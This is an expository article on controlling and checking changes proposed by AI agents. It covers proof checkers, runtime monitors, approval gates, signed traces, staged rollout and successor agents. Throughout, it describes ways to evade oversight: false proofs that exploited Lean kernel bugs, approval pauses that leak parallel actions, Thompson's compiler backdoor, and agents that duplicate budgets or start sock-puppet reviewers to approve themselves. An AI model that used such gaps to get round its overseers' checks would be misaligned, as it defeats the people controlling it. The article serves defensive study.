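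Che and colleagues tried this on 229 pairs of successive versions of files in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. They treated all 12,898 theorems in the earlier versions as approved. ProofPatch sent back 118 approvals. A tool that compared only the text of each statement would have missed 78 of these and sent back 54 others needlessly. ProofPatch necessarily missed none, because the test counted a change as real only if it met ProofPatch's own criterion.

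An AI agent also attempted 122 tasks several times each, for 344 runs in all. Some tasks invited it to alter a locked statement or leave a placeholder. No files that did either got through, but the agent submitted only 13 of them, so the test was smaller than the 344 runs suggest.

Checking whether the statement itself is right is harder to automate. ProofPatch looks for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. Of 1,527 statements that people had already judged, it flagged 47, and people had marked 45 of those as wrong. The other two are false when n = 0, so the tool may have been right about them too. But it found only about 5% of the wrong statements. Most of the ones it missed were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the original, which can be detected only by comparing the two.

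### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence on how the premises fail in practice is still fairly old. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several machines: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three had machine-checked proofs. The study found 16 bugs:

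- Eleven were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified core to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi erased its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar's proof assumed a network that never loses or repeats a message, but its messages travelled by a method that can do both.
- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could make the tools pass an incorrect program.
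- Two were in specifications. IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the protection against repeats, and the program still verified. In Chapar, a test checked a condition that the line above had just established, so it could never fail.

IronFleet's developers replied that their specification was never meant to cover repeated requests. That may be so, but someone who built on IronFleet could easily have assumed it did.

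In more than eight months of looking, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols that keep the machines consistent, which are notoriously hard to get right. Mature systems without proofs had many bugs in these protocols. So the proofs worked as intended, and the failures came from a few hundred lines of code and specification around them. The three systems studied were research prototypes, and they are too few to show how common such failures are.

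The researchers also tested the unproved parts by repeating network messages and interrupting writes to disk. These tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. An owner who accepts proofs from an agent could run similar tests, and could also break the program on purpose to see whether it still passes verification.

A more recent case was similar. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for inputs under a gigabyte. That theorem alone would also hold if compression and decompression both returned their input unchanged, though lean-zip has further proofs about the compressed format. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with a Claude agent and 105 million automatically generated tests.

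The tests found no memory faults in the library's own code, but a 156-byte file crashed the archive reader, which nobody had verified. The file gave the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program ran out of memory trying to make room for them. A second 156-byte file exposed a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. This file gave the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records, and the sum exceeded the largest number it could store and wrapped round to 23. It therefore reserved 23 bytes and tried to read the full stated size into them.

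### False proofs that the checker accepted

Proof checkers have bugs too, and AI models have become good at finding them. In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed several bugs that let its proof checker, called the kernel, accept a proof of "False". Any statement follows from a falsehood, so an attacker with such a proof could also get the kernel to accept a proof that deleting all three snapshots leaves one behind.

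Lean (2026) fixed the first of these on 22 July, after Patrick Hulin found it with GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel. It did not affect comparator, the tool Choir uses to check Lean statements.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account, which says that they issued a fix within an hour of receiving a reduced version of the proof on 28 July. This time, comparator was vulnerable. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The developers therefore advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both programs.

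Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, closed three more ways to prove "False", which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of these false proofs. The Lean project points out that all three need deliberately constructed input, so they don't affect people who check only their own work. But they matter for a gate that receives proofs from an untrusted agent.

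Parts of a proof checker outside the kernel can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short, bogus proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault in a function that cuts pieces out of text. It was published days after Anthropic's AI agents had completed a genuine proof, which was enormous.

A second checker makes an attack harder, because one false proof has to pass both. But checkers can share a bug, as AI reviewers can share a blind spot. The operator can also keep every accepted proof and recheck it after each bug fix to a checker. That takes little effort and would reveal a past deception, although it wouldn't restore deleted files.

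### Proofs about the physical world

Engineers can often describe a program's surroundings exactly because they design them. People disagree about how far proofs can extend to surroundings that engineers did not design. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes three components for AI systems in critical uses. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a bound on the chance of harm.

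Later that year, Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the models needed to prove safety against the most serious threats do not exist. A proof concerns symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. Nobody has a description of living bodies or whole societies that is detailed enough to predict harm, and nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use one. Dickson also doubted that AI would supply such models in time to help.

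Defenders of the proposal, including its co-author Nora Ammann, reply that a model need not be complete or exact. It can be deliberately cautious, covering every outcome that can really happen and some that can't. If none of the outcomes it covers is harmful, no real outcome is either.

Consider a warehouse vehicle that never exceeds 5 metres a second and can always slow down by at least 2.5 metres a second every second. Its stopping distance is at most

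v² / 2a = 5² / (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres.

If we ignore reaction time, we can prove that a vehicle travelling at 5 metres a second will never hit a stationary object if its controller brakes when the object is 5 metres ahead. The proof needs only a minimum braking rate, not a theory of tyres or concrete. But if someone spills oil and the rate falls to 1 metre a second every second, the vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but the vehicle no longer brakes at the minimum rate the proof assumes.

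A probability bound has the same weakness. If the chance of harm is at most ε when the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is δ, then the overall chance of harm is at most ε + δ. Suppose a proof gives ε as one in a million, but the engineers think there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something like the oil. The overall bound is then about 1%, and proving a smaller ε would hardly lower it.

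The answer seems to depend on the hazard. The defenders are right about the vehicle, because engineers can measure its brakes and leave a safety margin. Dickson's objection is much stronger for a question such as whether a newly designed protein would harm people, because nobody knows a cautious bound that would still let useful proteins through. The owner can sometimes avoid that question by restricting the system, for example to proteins from an approved list, but the system then loses most of its usefulness.

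The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is a £59 million programme, initially led by Dalrymple, at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* cites a lack of research into quantitative safety guarantees as the original motivation. One part of the programme, TA1, was to build a common language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs. Another, TA2, was to fund a team to develop the machine learning the method needed.

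ARIA stopped the selection for TA2's second phase shortly before applications closed, and expanded TA1 instead. It explained in November 2025 that the programme's leaders had come to expect that they would probably choose nobody, because general-purpose AI models were likely to gain many of the same abilities soon (ARIA, 2025).

Ammann has since become the programme's director and written a new version of its thesis. ARIA says the programme is shifting towards application, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is now backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including systems that contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

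ARIA attributed the end of TA2 to progress in AI and did not concede Dickson's point in its explanation. But the new projects mostly concern programs and chips, for which good models already exist or are within reach. Even if they all succeed, they will provide little evidence about whether anyone can build an adequate model of a human body or an economy.

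## Checks at and after execution

A change that is safe when the approvers sign it can be harmful by the time the executor runs it. Suppose three administrators inspect /backups/active/ at 14:00 and approve its deletion. At 14:20, a colleague moves the restore points there from volume B, which is failing. At 14:30, the executor runs the command and deletes the restore points.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. An expiry time short enough to prevent it would also void many approvals that have to wait for a person.

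### A second check just before the action

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) divides the gate in two. An "airlock" decides whether to admit a change, using fixed rules, a panel of AI reviewers, human signatures or a combination, depending on how much harm the change could do. A "broker", the only component that can alter the system, carries out admitted changes. When the airlock admits a change, it signs a certificate that contains the change, a hash of the evidence, the version of the rules it applied, a short validity window and a "revocation epoch". The epoch is a counter that the operator's control software advances to cancel outstanding certificates.

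Before acting, the broker runs its own checks:

- The airlock's signature is valid and covers this exact change.
- The current time falls within the validity window.
- The certificate's epoch and rule version are still the current ones.
- The live state still matches the evidence, within margins that the rules set. He and Yu call a mismatch "drift".

In the example, the colleague could report the failing volume as an incident, which would advance the epoch from, say, 17 to 18. The broker would then refuse every certificate from epoch 17. If the colleague reported nothing, the drift check could still find new files by comparing the directory with the listing that the administrators saw. If a network fault prevents the broker from learning the current epoch, the broker refuses all high-consequence changes.

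The drift check can compare only what the evidence contains. Suppose /backups/active/ holds older restore points that the company can spare as long as volume B works. If volume B fails at 14:20, the directory still looks exactly as it did at 14:00. A check of the directory alone would pass, and the deletion would destroy the company's last copies. The evidence therefore has to include the facts that made the deletion acceptable, in this case that volume B holds a copy staff can restore.

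A small gap also remains between the drift check and the deletion. A storage system can close it for a single record by making the check part of the action, as in "delete this record if its version number is still 41". That doesn't work across two volumes, so the operator has to lock both against changes or accept the risk that one changes during the gap. Volume B could also fail during the deletion, which can take minutes for a million files.

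He and Yu ran 500 sample changes through a prototype five times each, for a total of 2,500 attempts. Three engineers had labelled every change with the correct decision and level of scrutiny. The broker took a median of 0.15 milliseconds to verify a certificate, and a new epoch reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds in 95% of cases. The prototype assigned the same level of scrutiny as the engineers for 96.8% of changes. They reported an unsafe admission rate of 0.4%. If that is a share of all attempts, 10 were unsafe admissions, possibly the same two changes in each of the five runs.

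None of these figures measures how often the drift check catches a change in the state. The test ran on one workstation with simulated target systems and recorded or synthetic evidence, and the results don't include how many approvals went stale before execution. The 0.15 milliseconds apparently covers only the signature and epoch checks. Comparing the evidence with a live system would take longer, and a trial restoration could take hours.

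### Safety and liveness

Some harm comes from a series of actions, none of which looks wrong by itself. A runtime monitor observes a system as it runs and raises an alarm or intervenes when a stated rule has been broken or is about to be. Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of rule, and how much a monitor can do depends on the kind.

An execution can be written as a sequence of events, e₁, e₂, e₃, and so on. A property divides all possible sequences into those that satisfy it and those that violate it.

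- With a safety property, every violation happens at some definite point, and nothing that follows can undo it. "Never delete a backup before verifying a snapshot" is an example.
- With a liveness property, any finite sequence can still be continued so that the property holds. "Every failed backup is eventually repeated" is an example, because however long we have waited, someone might repeat the backup tomorrow.

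Leslie Lamport drew this distinction in 1977. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later proved that every property of this kind is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. "Safety" in this technical sense has nothing to do with harm, so "never print the letter q" is a safety property. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. If the rule is "repeat every failed backup within 24 hours", the log shows a violation as soon as 24 hours pass without a repeat.

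### A monitor with three states

A monitor for "no deletion before a verified snapshot" needs to track only three states: no new snapshot, an unverified one, or a verified one. The table shows its response to each event.

| Current state | Snapshot taken | Snapshot verified | Deletion requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Go to Unverified | Stay in None | Halt the agent |
| Unverified | Stay in Unverified | Go to Verified | Halt the agent |
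| Verified | Stay in Verified | Stay in Verified | Allow, then go to None |

Suppose an agent takes a snapshot, verifies it and requests a deletion. The monitor goes from None to Unverified to Verified, allows the deletion and returns to None. If the agent then requests a second deletion, the monitor halts it, because this version of the rule requires a new snapshot for each deletion. An owner who wants one snapshot to cover several deletions could have the monitor stay in Verified.

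Suppose the agent takes a snapshot, requests the deletion and plans to verify the snapshot afterwards. The monitor is in the Unverified state when the request arrives, so it halts the agent. The agent would have performed all the right steps, but it would have discovered a bad snapshot only after the deletion.

The monitor tracks events, so its state can differ from reality. If someone removes the verified snapshot by a route the monitor doesn't cover, the monitor stays in Verified and allows the next deletion. Like the gate, it needs complete mediation. It also has to detect deletions, which is difficult if the agent can write its own shell commands.

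### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000 Schneider proved that a monitor which observes the events so far, and can only halt the system, enforces nothing but safety properties. If such a monitor rejects an execution, it does so after some finite number of events. Because its decision depends only on those events, it must reject every execution that begins with them. Any violation of the property it enforces therefore happens at a definite point and can't be undone by later events, which is the definition of a safety property.

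A halting monitor can't enforce some safety properties, such as the 24-hour deadline for repeating a backup, because the deadline can still pass while the agent is halted. It also can't ensure that a restoration finishes, because it can only stop actions.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied more capable monitors, which can edit an agent's actions by suppressing or inserting them. When the agent requests a deletion in the state None, an editing monitor could take a snapshot, verify it and then allow the deletion, so the agent's work continues. It could also hold back the steps of a transaction until the last one arrives, then release them together. This lets it enforce some properties that are not safety properties, such as "every transfer that begins is eventually completed". If the agent never completes the transfer, the monitor never releases the first step, so no transfer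 begins outside the monitor.

Holding steps back works only if the agent can continue without their results. An agent that needs a file's contents to choose its next step can't wait for the monitor to release the read at the end. Inserted actions can also do harm. An automatic snapshot could fill the disk, and the database agent's original problem was a volume at 95% of capacity.

### Shields and fallback controllers

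A machine in motion often can't simply halt, so engineers pair a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one they trust. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a monitor switches control to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

The switch has to come early enough to allow for the time between checks. The warehouse vehicle, for example, travels at 5 metres a second and needs 5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance five times a second, the vehicle can travel another metre between checks, so the monitor has to brake whenever an object is within 6 metres.

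A shield is a related device that corrects individual actions. Roderick Bloem and colleagues showed in 2015 how to compute one automatically from a formal specification. Their method treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the shield can keep the specification satisfied whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks or replaces any action that would take the system outside those states.

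For the backups, suppose the rule is that one restorable copy must always exist, that at most one copy can fail between actions, and that the shield can make one new copy at each step. With two copies, an ordinary monitor would allow one to be deleted, since the other remains. The shield would refuse, because the remaining copy might fail next. With three copies, the shield would allow the deletion, because if one of the remaining two failed, it could copy the other. If two copies can fail at once, for instance because both are on the same volume, the shield's calculation is wrong.

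Operators also have to choose the fallback with care. Freezing every change can do harm, because a disk may then fill up and stop a database from accepting new data. A better fallback for the database agent might be to add temporary storage and call an administrator.

### Monitors for AI agents

AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published in 2025, is a small language for rules that constrain an AI agent as it runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule could trigger on any shell command, check whether the command deletes files on a backup volume and, if it does, ask a person. Other responses stop the agent, run a substitute action or make the model reconsider.

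In Wang and colleagues' tests, the rules prevented unsafe actions by coding agents in over 90% of cases and eliminated hazardous actions by simulated household robots, while adding only milliseconds of delay. The results were weaker when OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, wrote the rules. In the household tasks, about 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only about 71% of the hazards. Missing rules are harder to notice than bad ones because they raise no false alarms.

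VeriGuard, from researchers at Google in the same year, checks the rules before the agent starts. A model turns the owner's requirements into policy code and formal conditions, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises the code. Once the agent is running, the policy examines each proposed action. The slow verification happens in advance, so checks during a task can be quick. But if the model misunderstands the requirements, the verifier can still approve code that meets the wrong conditions.

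Such monitors are useful only if blocking an action actually stops it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this in six widely used frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five can pause an agent until a person approves an action, but in all five the pause held up only one branch of the agent's work.

Suppose the database agent requests approval to delete /backups/active/ and, in the same step, deletes an old encryption key, which needs no approval. An administrator realises that the agent has misunderstood its task and rejects the request. The directory survives, but the agent had deleted the key before anyone could answer, so the encrypted copy of the backups may be lost.

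Khan measured this leak in 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. The 363 actions that came after the approval waited for the decision, and 331 parallel actions in later steps also didn't run during the pause. A developer who puts every risky action after the approval therefore gets the expected behaviour, but this is harder to arrange when the model decides which actions to run in parallel.

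The other stop functions had faults too:

- In all six frameworks, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled.
- LangGraph and its JavaScript version repeated an action that came before the approval when the run resumed, which for a payment would mean paying twice. Three other frameworks avoided this by saving completed work.
- Some actions took effect after a timeout. OpenAI's SDK avoids one form of this by refusing to attach its timeout to a tool that it can't interrupt.

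It is less clear how often the approval leak matters in practice. Khan gave several models ten tasks designed to elicit it and recorded how often they put a risky action and a harmless lookup in the same step. GPT-4o, which is now an old model, did so in 14% of runs, and some others almost never did. A lookup that runs during a pause does no damage, so these rates measure the opportunity for harm. When real models were used with unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked. But on a benchmark of more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't arise.

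Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program through which every action with an outside effect must pass. It holds actions during a pause, cancels rejected ones, drops repeats and blocks any from a cancelled run. In tests on all six frameworks, it prevented every violation that Khan had measured and added about a millisecond per write. These results assume complete mediation, meaning that no such action bypasses the gate. They also cover only safety properties, so SoundGate could hold an action forever without breaking its guarantee. No gate can recall an action that has already taken effect, such as a payment the agent has submitted.

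### What a signed trace establishes

Once an action has run, a reliable record helps investigators find out what happened. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) propose a signed trace for this purpose. A gateway allows or denies each action, a separate component carries it out, and a recorder signs every event along with a hash of the previous event. Altering an entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry.

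A program accepts the trace only if the run began under an authorisation that was in force and the chain of hashes and signatures is unbroken. Every recorded effect must also be covered by its own signed "allow", and no effect may follow from a denial. The recorded inputs, such as replies from outside services, must match those the replay needs, so that an investigator can reconstruct the run without calling those services again.

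An accepted trace doesn't rule out unrecorded effects. To address this, Rhodes and Kang give a single component all the credentials needed to make changes and have the recorder seal each event before its effect takes place. They prove a bound on the chance that an accepted trace hides a violation. The chance of a forged signature or a hash collision is negligible, so the bound depends almost entirely on the chance of a deployment failure, such as an unrecorded effect, an undeclared input or a faulty clock.

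The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to the running time of a batch of parallel tasks. In Rhodes and Kang's own tests, the checks rejected traces from runs where an action had bypassed the gateway or someone had altered the record. They call these measurements preliminary.

The trace of the original backup deletion would be valid, showing a permitted request, a signed "allow" and a completed deletion. It might also contain the log line that led the agent to misread "active", which would help the company write a better rule but would not bring back the restore points.

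### Releasing a change in stages

A staged rollout can limit the damage when a faulty change is meant for many machines. Engineers install the new version on a few machines, watch for problems and then widen the release. If something goes wrong, they roll back, returning the machines to the earlier version.

The benefit depends on how quickly the change spreads and how long a fault takes to show. Suppose a company has N machines, gives a change to n₀ of them first and doubles the number every T hours. If the change damages each machine on arrival and the company stops the release after D hours, the number of damaged machines is

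n₀ × 2^(D/T), up to a maximum of N.

With 10,000 machines, a first group of 100 and a doubling time of 6 hours, the results are:

| Time until the company stops the release | Damaged machines |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 126 |
| 24 hours | 1,600 |
| 48 hours | 10,000 |

Now suppose the company notices 90% of harmful faults after 2 hours and the other 10% after 48 hours. The expected damage from a faulty change is

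0.9 × 126 + 0.1 × 10,000 ≈ 1,113 machines.

The expected damage is 1,113 machines, far fewer than the 10,000 the company would damage by releasing to every machine at once. Slow faults account for 1,000 of the 1,113, so a faster alarm for quick faults would hardly help. Noticing quick faults immediately would only reduce the expected damage to 1,090 machines.

Slowing the release helps much more. With a doubling time of 24 hours, the company would damage 106 machines in the 2-hour case and 400 in the 48-hour case, for an expected total of about 135. But a good change would take almost a week to reach every machine, instead of about 40 hours. If the change repairs a security hole, machines stay vulnerable until it reaches them.

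### Why rollback can't undo every change

Rollback restores a program or a setting, but not whatever the program did while it ran. For one damaged machine, the cost is roughly

h × t + L,

where h is the cost per hour of the fault, t is the number of hours until rollback finishes, and L is the loss that remains afterwards. If a crash costs $50 an hour and destroys nothing, a rollback after 2 hours limits the cost to $100. If the change also deletes files worth $20,000, the same rollback leaves a cost of $20,100. Halving the rollback time would save $50.

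The backup deletion is worse because it may cause no visible fault. A company could run a cleanup script on one database a day, and the script could pass every daily check while deleting each database's restore points. The company would discover the loss when it next needed to restore something. Running the script in stages doesn't help a company with only one backup volume, since the first stage does all the damage.

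The operator can sometimes make such an action reversible for a while. For example, the executor can move the files to a holding area and erase them after 30 days. This works if the company notices mistakes within that time, for example through weekly trial restorations that use only the remaining copies. However, the files still take up space until they are erased, and the deletion was meant to free space. Moving them to cheaper storage would free that space while keeping them recoverable. The executor has to hold an email or a payment before sending it, because the sender usually can't reverse it afterwards.

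### A fault that waited more than three months

Staged rollout relies on the assumption that a fault will appear while engineers are watching. The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 is a strong counterexample. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic for its email service, Exchange Online. The defect existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used.

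Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* quotes the company's preliminary report, which traces the defect to a fix for a previous problem. Microsoft began installing the fix in July. The fix went through the company's "safe deployment" process, reached servers worldwide over several weeks and ran for more than three months without causing trouble. Load tests before the release had missed the defect because they used older, weaker hardware. The fault was a form of lock contention, in which many tasks queue for the same resource. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that it was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

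Three conditions then coincided. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved onto the same gateway about 15 hours earlier, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft describes this combination as within normal operating limits, although Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) suggests extraordinary bad luck. If a load test on current hardware had covered those limits, it might well have exposed the defect in July.

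Losing 14% of capacity raises the load on each remaining server by about 16% if traffic stays the same. As servers stopped responding, automatic systems sent their traffic to others, which then failed too. According to Information Age, more than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which covers the final report, gives that figure for North America only. With 80% of servers gone, the rest would face five times their usual load. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate fault kept them from working.

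Rollback was slow for two reasons. According to a Microsoft executive quoted by iTnews, the normal tools for reversing a release couldn't quickly undo a change that was several months old, so engineers had to build a new update that restored the earlier code. Each server also needed five steps, including two restarts, according to El Cronista, and waiting traffic overwhelmed many servers as soon as they returned. Engineers received the first high-priority alert at about 16:20 UTC and began reversing the change on part of the system 15 hours later, at 07:20.

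IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Email stayed in queues, and Microsoft found that no business messages were permanently lost. But some British hospitals cancelled operations, and restoring the servers did not reverse those cancellations.

Microsoft's first public statement called the cause "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that the company ruled out AI agents. The final report also ruled out the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista. The case is still relevant to changes proposed by AI agents, because a dormant fault produces no symptoms for early observers to notice, whoever wrote it.

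The fault in the July release stayed hidden for three months, so watching the release for another month would not have helped. Windows Central reports that Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide the gateway's capacity into separate parts and change how Teams traffic moves during a failure. Smaller zones can limit the damage from an undiscovered fault, provided Microsoft tests the barriers between them under the load of a real failure.

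## Changes to the agent or to the gate itself

The deletions, patches and releases described so far do not alter the gate, so if one of them does harm, the same gate still checks the next change. If a change alters the gate's own rules, the altered rules determine what else gets in. A change to the agent has a similar effect, because the new version writes the later proposals and may write its own successor. Wrongly allowing either kind of change can therefore lead to many more wrong approvals.

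### A compiler that reinserts its own flaw

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes the classic example, an attack through a compiler, the program that translates readable source code into machine code. Programmers wrote the C compiler in C, so they build each new version with the previous one.

Thompson introduced the idea with a harmless example. In C, "\v" stands for the vertical tab, character number 11. A programmer adds it by writing 11 into the compiler's source once and building the compiler. The next version's source can then define "\v" as "\v". The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler still produces it because each one gets it from the compiler that built it.

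The attack hides malicious code in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the source of Unix's login program. When the compiler translates that program, it inserts a back door, so that login accepts a password known to the attacker as well as the user's own.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code that recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces.
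3. The attacker builds this compiler, installs it as the official one and deletes both pieces from the source.

Anyone who then reads the source of the compiler or the login program finds nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from its clean source doesn't help either, because the installed compiler puts both pieces back. A gate that checked every later change to the source would miss the attack as long as builds used the bad compiler.

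Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Almost nobody can follow that advice. He added that an attacker could also use other tools, or even a processor's microcode, where the flaw would be harder to find. An AI agent that writes its own successor could pass on a flaw in much the same way if the flaw affects how the agent edits its own code.

### Checking one compiler with another

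There is a partial answer that doesn't require writing everything oneself. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, presents a test that detects Thompson's attack using a second, independent compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, its source s, and the independent compiler B:

1. Compile s with B. The result, X, has different bytes from A, because B generates machine code differently. But X should behave as s prescribes.
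2. Compile s with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compile s with A. Call the result Z.
4. Compare Y and Z byte by byte.

If A is honest, A and X both carry out the procedure that s describes. Given the same input, they produce the same output, so Y and Z match. If A contains Thompson's code, A puts it into Z. Unless B inserted it too, Y doesn't contain it, and the two files differ.

The test needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, since otherwise Y and Z could differ even without hidden code. B may have bugs, as long as it translates s correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden code as A. A quorum's approvers likewise must not share a fault. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

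An operator can apply the same method to the compilers that build the agent's or the gate's software. It doesn't work well for model weights, because two training runs on the same data usually give different weights even when nobody has tampered with either. A mismatch would therefore not be evidence of tampering.

### Two successors with one budget

A new version of an agent can be harmless by itself but cause trouble because of how many versions are running. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give an example in which an agent may make certain payments, spend at most 100 units and occupy one place in the production system. The agent writes two new versions of itself, both with harmless code changes. The gate checks that each version stays within the agent's limits, then gives it the agent's permissions. Together, the two versions can now spend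 200 units and occupy two places.

The same thing can happen with backups. Suppose the company has three restorable snapshots and lets its agent delete two. If two successors each inherit the full allowance, they can delete all three without either exceeding it.

Permissions can also combine. If one successor is allowed to read customer records and the other is allowed to send messages outside the company, together they could leak the records, even though nobody authorised any single agent to do that.

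Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger outside the agents' control that divides authority among successors instead of copying it. In simplified form, the ledger enforces this rule for each budget:

total spent so far + amounts the live versions may still spend ≤ original grant.

Suppose the first agent has spent 25 of its 100 units. It can pass on at most 75, for example 45 to one successor and 30 to another. If the first successor spends 20, the total spent is 45 and the two can still spend 25 + 30 = 55, so spent and unspent units still total 100. Creating more successors later divides the unspent units further but never increases their total.

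The prototype allows only one live version to hold a permission such as "read customer records". The ledger also checks each whole action, including its data, destination and purpose, against a single version's permissions. Sending customer records to an outsider would therefore need one permission that covers the whole action. This works only if the gate can detect customer records in an outgoing message, which is difficult if an agent has summarised or encoded them.

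The old agent must also stop when its successors start. The ledger does both in one step, so a crash can't leave old and new versions spending the same money. Zhu and Wang interrupted a replacement at 16 points while the ledger was writing to disk. On restarting, the ledger recovered the complete state from before the replacement 12 times and from after it 4 times.

### Approval, revocation and rollback of successors

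An agent that could approve its own successor would need no outside consent for any change to itself. Forbidding the agent to sign for itself isn't enough, because it could start three reviewer programs under different names and have them approve. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore requires approval from someone who is not ultimately controlled by the same party as the proposer, so the three reviewers' approvals would not count. The protocol takes the controlling parties from a fixed register, and it can't detect two parties that are registered as separate but secretly work together.

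If the operator withdraws an agent's authority, all its descendants lose theirs too. Each version's record lists its ancestors, and the ledger checks that list for revoked agents whenever the version tries to act. So a descendant that was offline during the revocation can't use its old permission later.

Rolling back to an earlier version of the agent needs similar care. If the ledger identified versions by their code alone, the restored version might recover its old budget and any permission that the operator had since revoked. In Zhu and Wang's design, the restored version gets a new number and needs a new approval, and earlier spending still counts against the budget. In one test, an agent had used 90 of 100 tokens, and its successor could use only the remaining 10.

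The main evaluation has 32 cases, 14 that the gate should allow and 18 that it should deny. Zhu and Wang sent each case to the ledger by two routes, and all 64 decisions matched the expected answers. A separately written checker then accepted all the records. It also rejected all 28 records in which someone had altered an important fact and recomputed the surrounding hashes. Since the hashes matched, the checker had to detect that the facts were inconsistent.

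Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the expected answers, so these results show mainly that the program follows its specification. They also show that a simple test set would rarely reveal the problem. A simulated gate that checked each version separately against its parent's limits gave the right answer in 29 of the 32 cases, and one of its three errors was the duplicated budget.

Zhu and Wang are careful about what they don't claim:

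- The protocol doesn't determine whether a new version's code behaves like the old code.
- It doesn't show that an approver's judgement was correct.
- It doesn't cover actions that bypass the gate.
- It can't reverse an action that has already happened.

The prototype also doesn't check public-key signatures, and neither the protocol nor the prototype supports merging two versions into one with both as parents.

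*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon with similar rules. An agent cannot grant itself authority, and it cannot give an agent it creates more authority than it has itself. Eisenach and colleagues used Lean, the proof language discussed earlier, to prove that the code the system runs follows these rules. An agent can also write new tools for itself, but each tool must declare the permissions it needs, and the system limits the tool to those permissions. The paper lists what each theorem leaves out. For example, the theorem on budgets covers one round of lending, and later loans would need a further proof.

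### Rules that an agent may tighten but not loosen

In the cases so far, the agent has changed while the gate's rules have stayed the same. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) lets a system propose changes to its own rules. Changes that make the rules stricter can take effect automatically once they pass the tests, but a person must always accept changes that make them looser.

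The rules are tighter if every change they allow is one that the old rules would also have allowed:

Allow_new(c, s) ⇒ Allow_old(c, s), for every change c and state s.

If the new rules admit nothing that the old rules rejected, they preserve any invariant that the old rules kept true through every sequence of changes. The gate doesn't have to rely on the proposer's motives or its description of the change. In Soni's system, a program compares the old and new rules to determine whether the change tightens or loosens them.

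The system can propose new thresholds and new blocked categories, but its proposals cannot refer to the tests or to the program that judges them. Each proposal must also include a prediction of its effects on recorded cases, and the system automatically closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong. In one demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying a person from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 after evidence of near misses.

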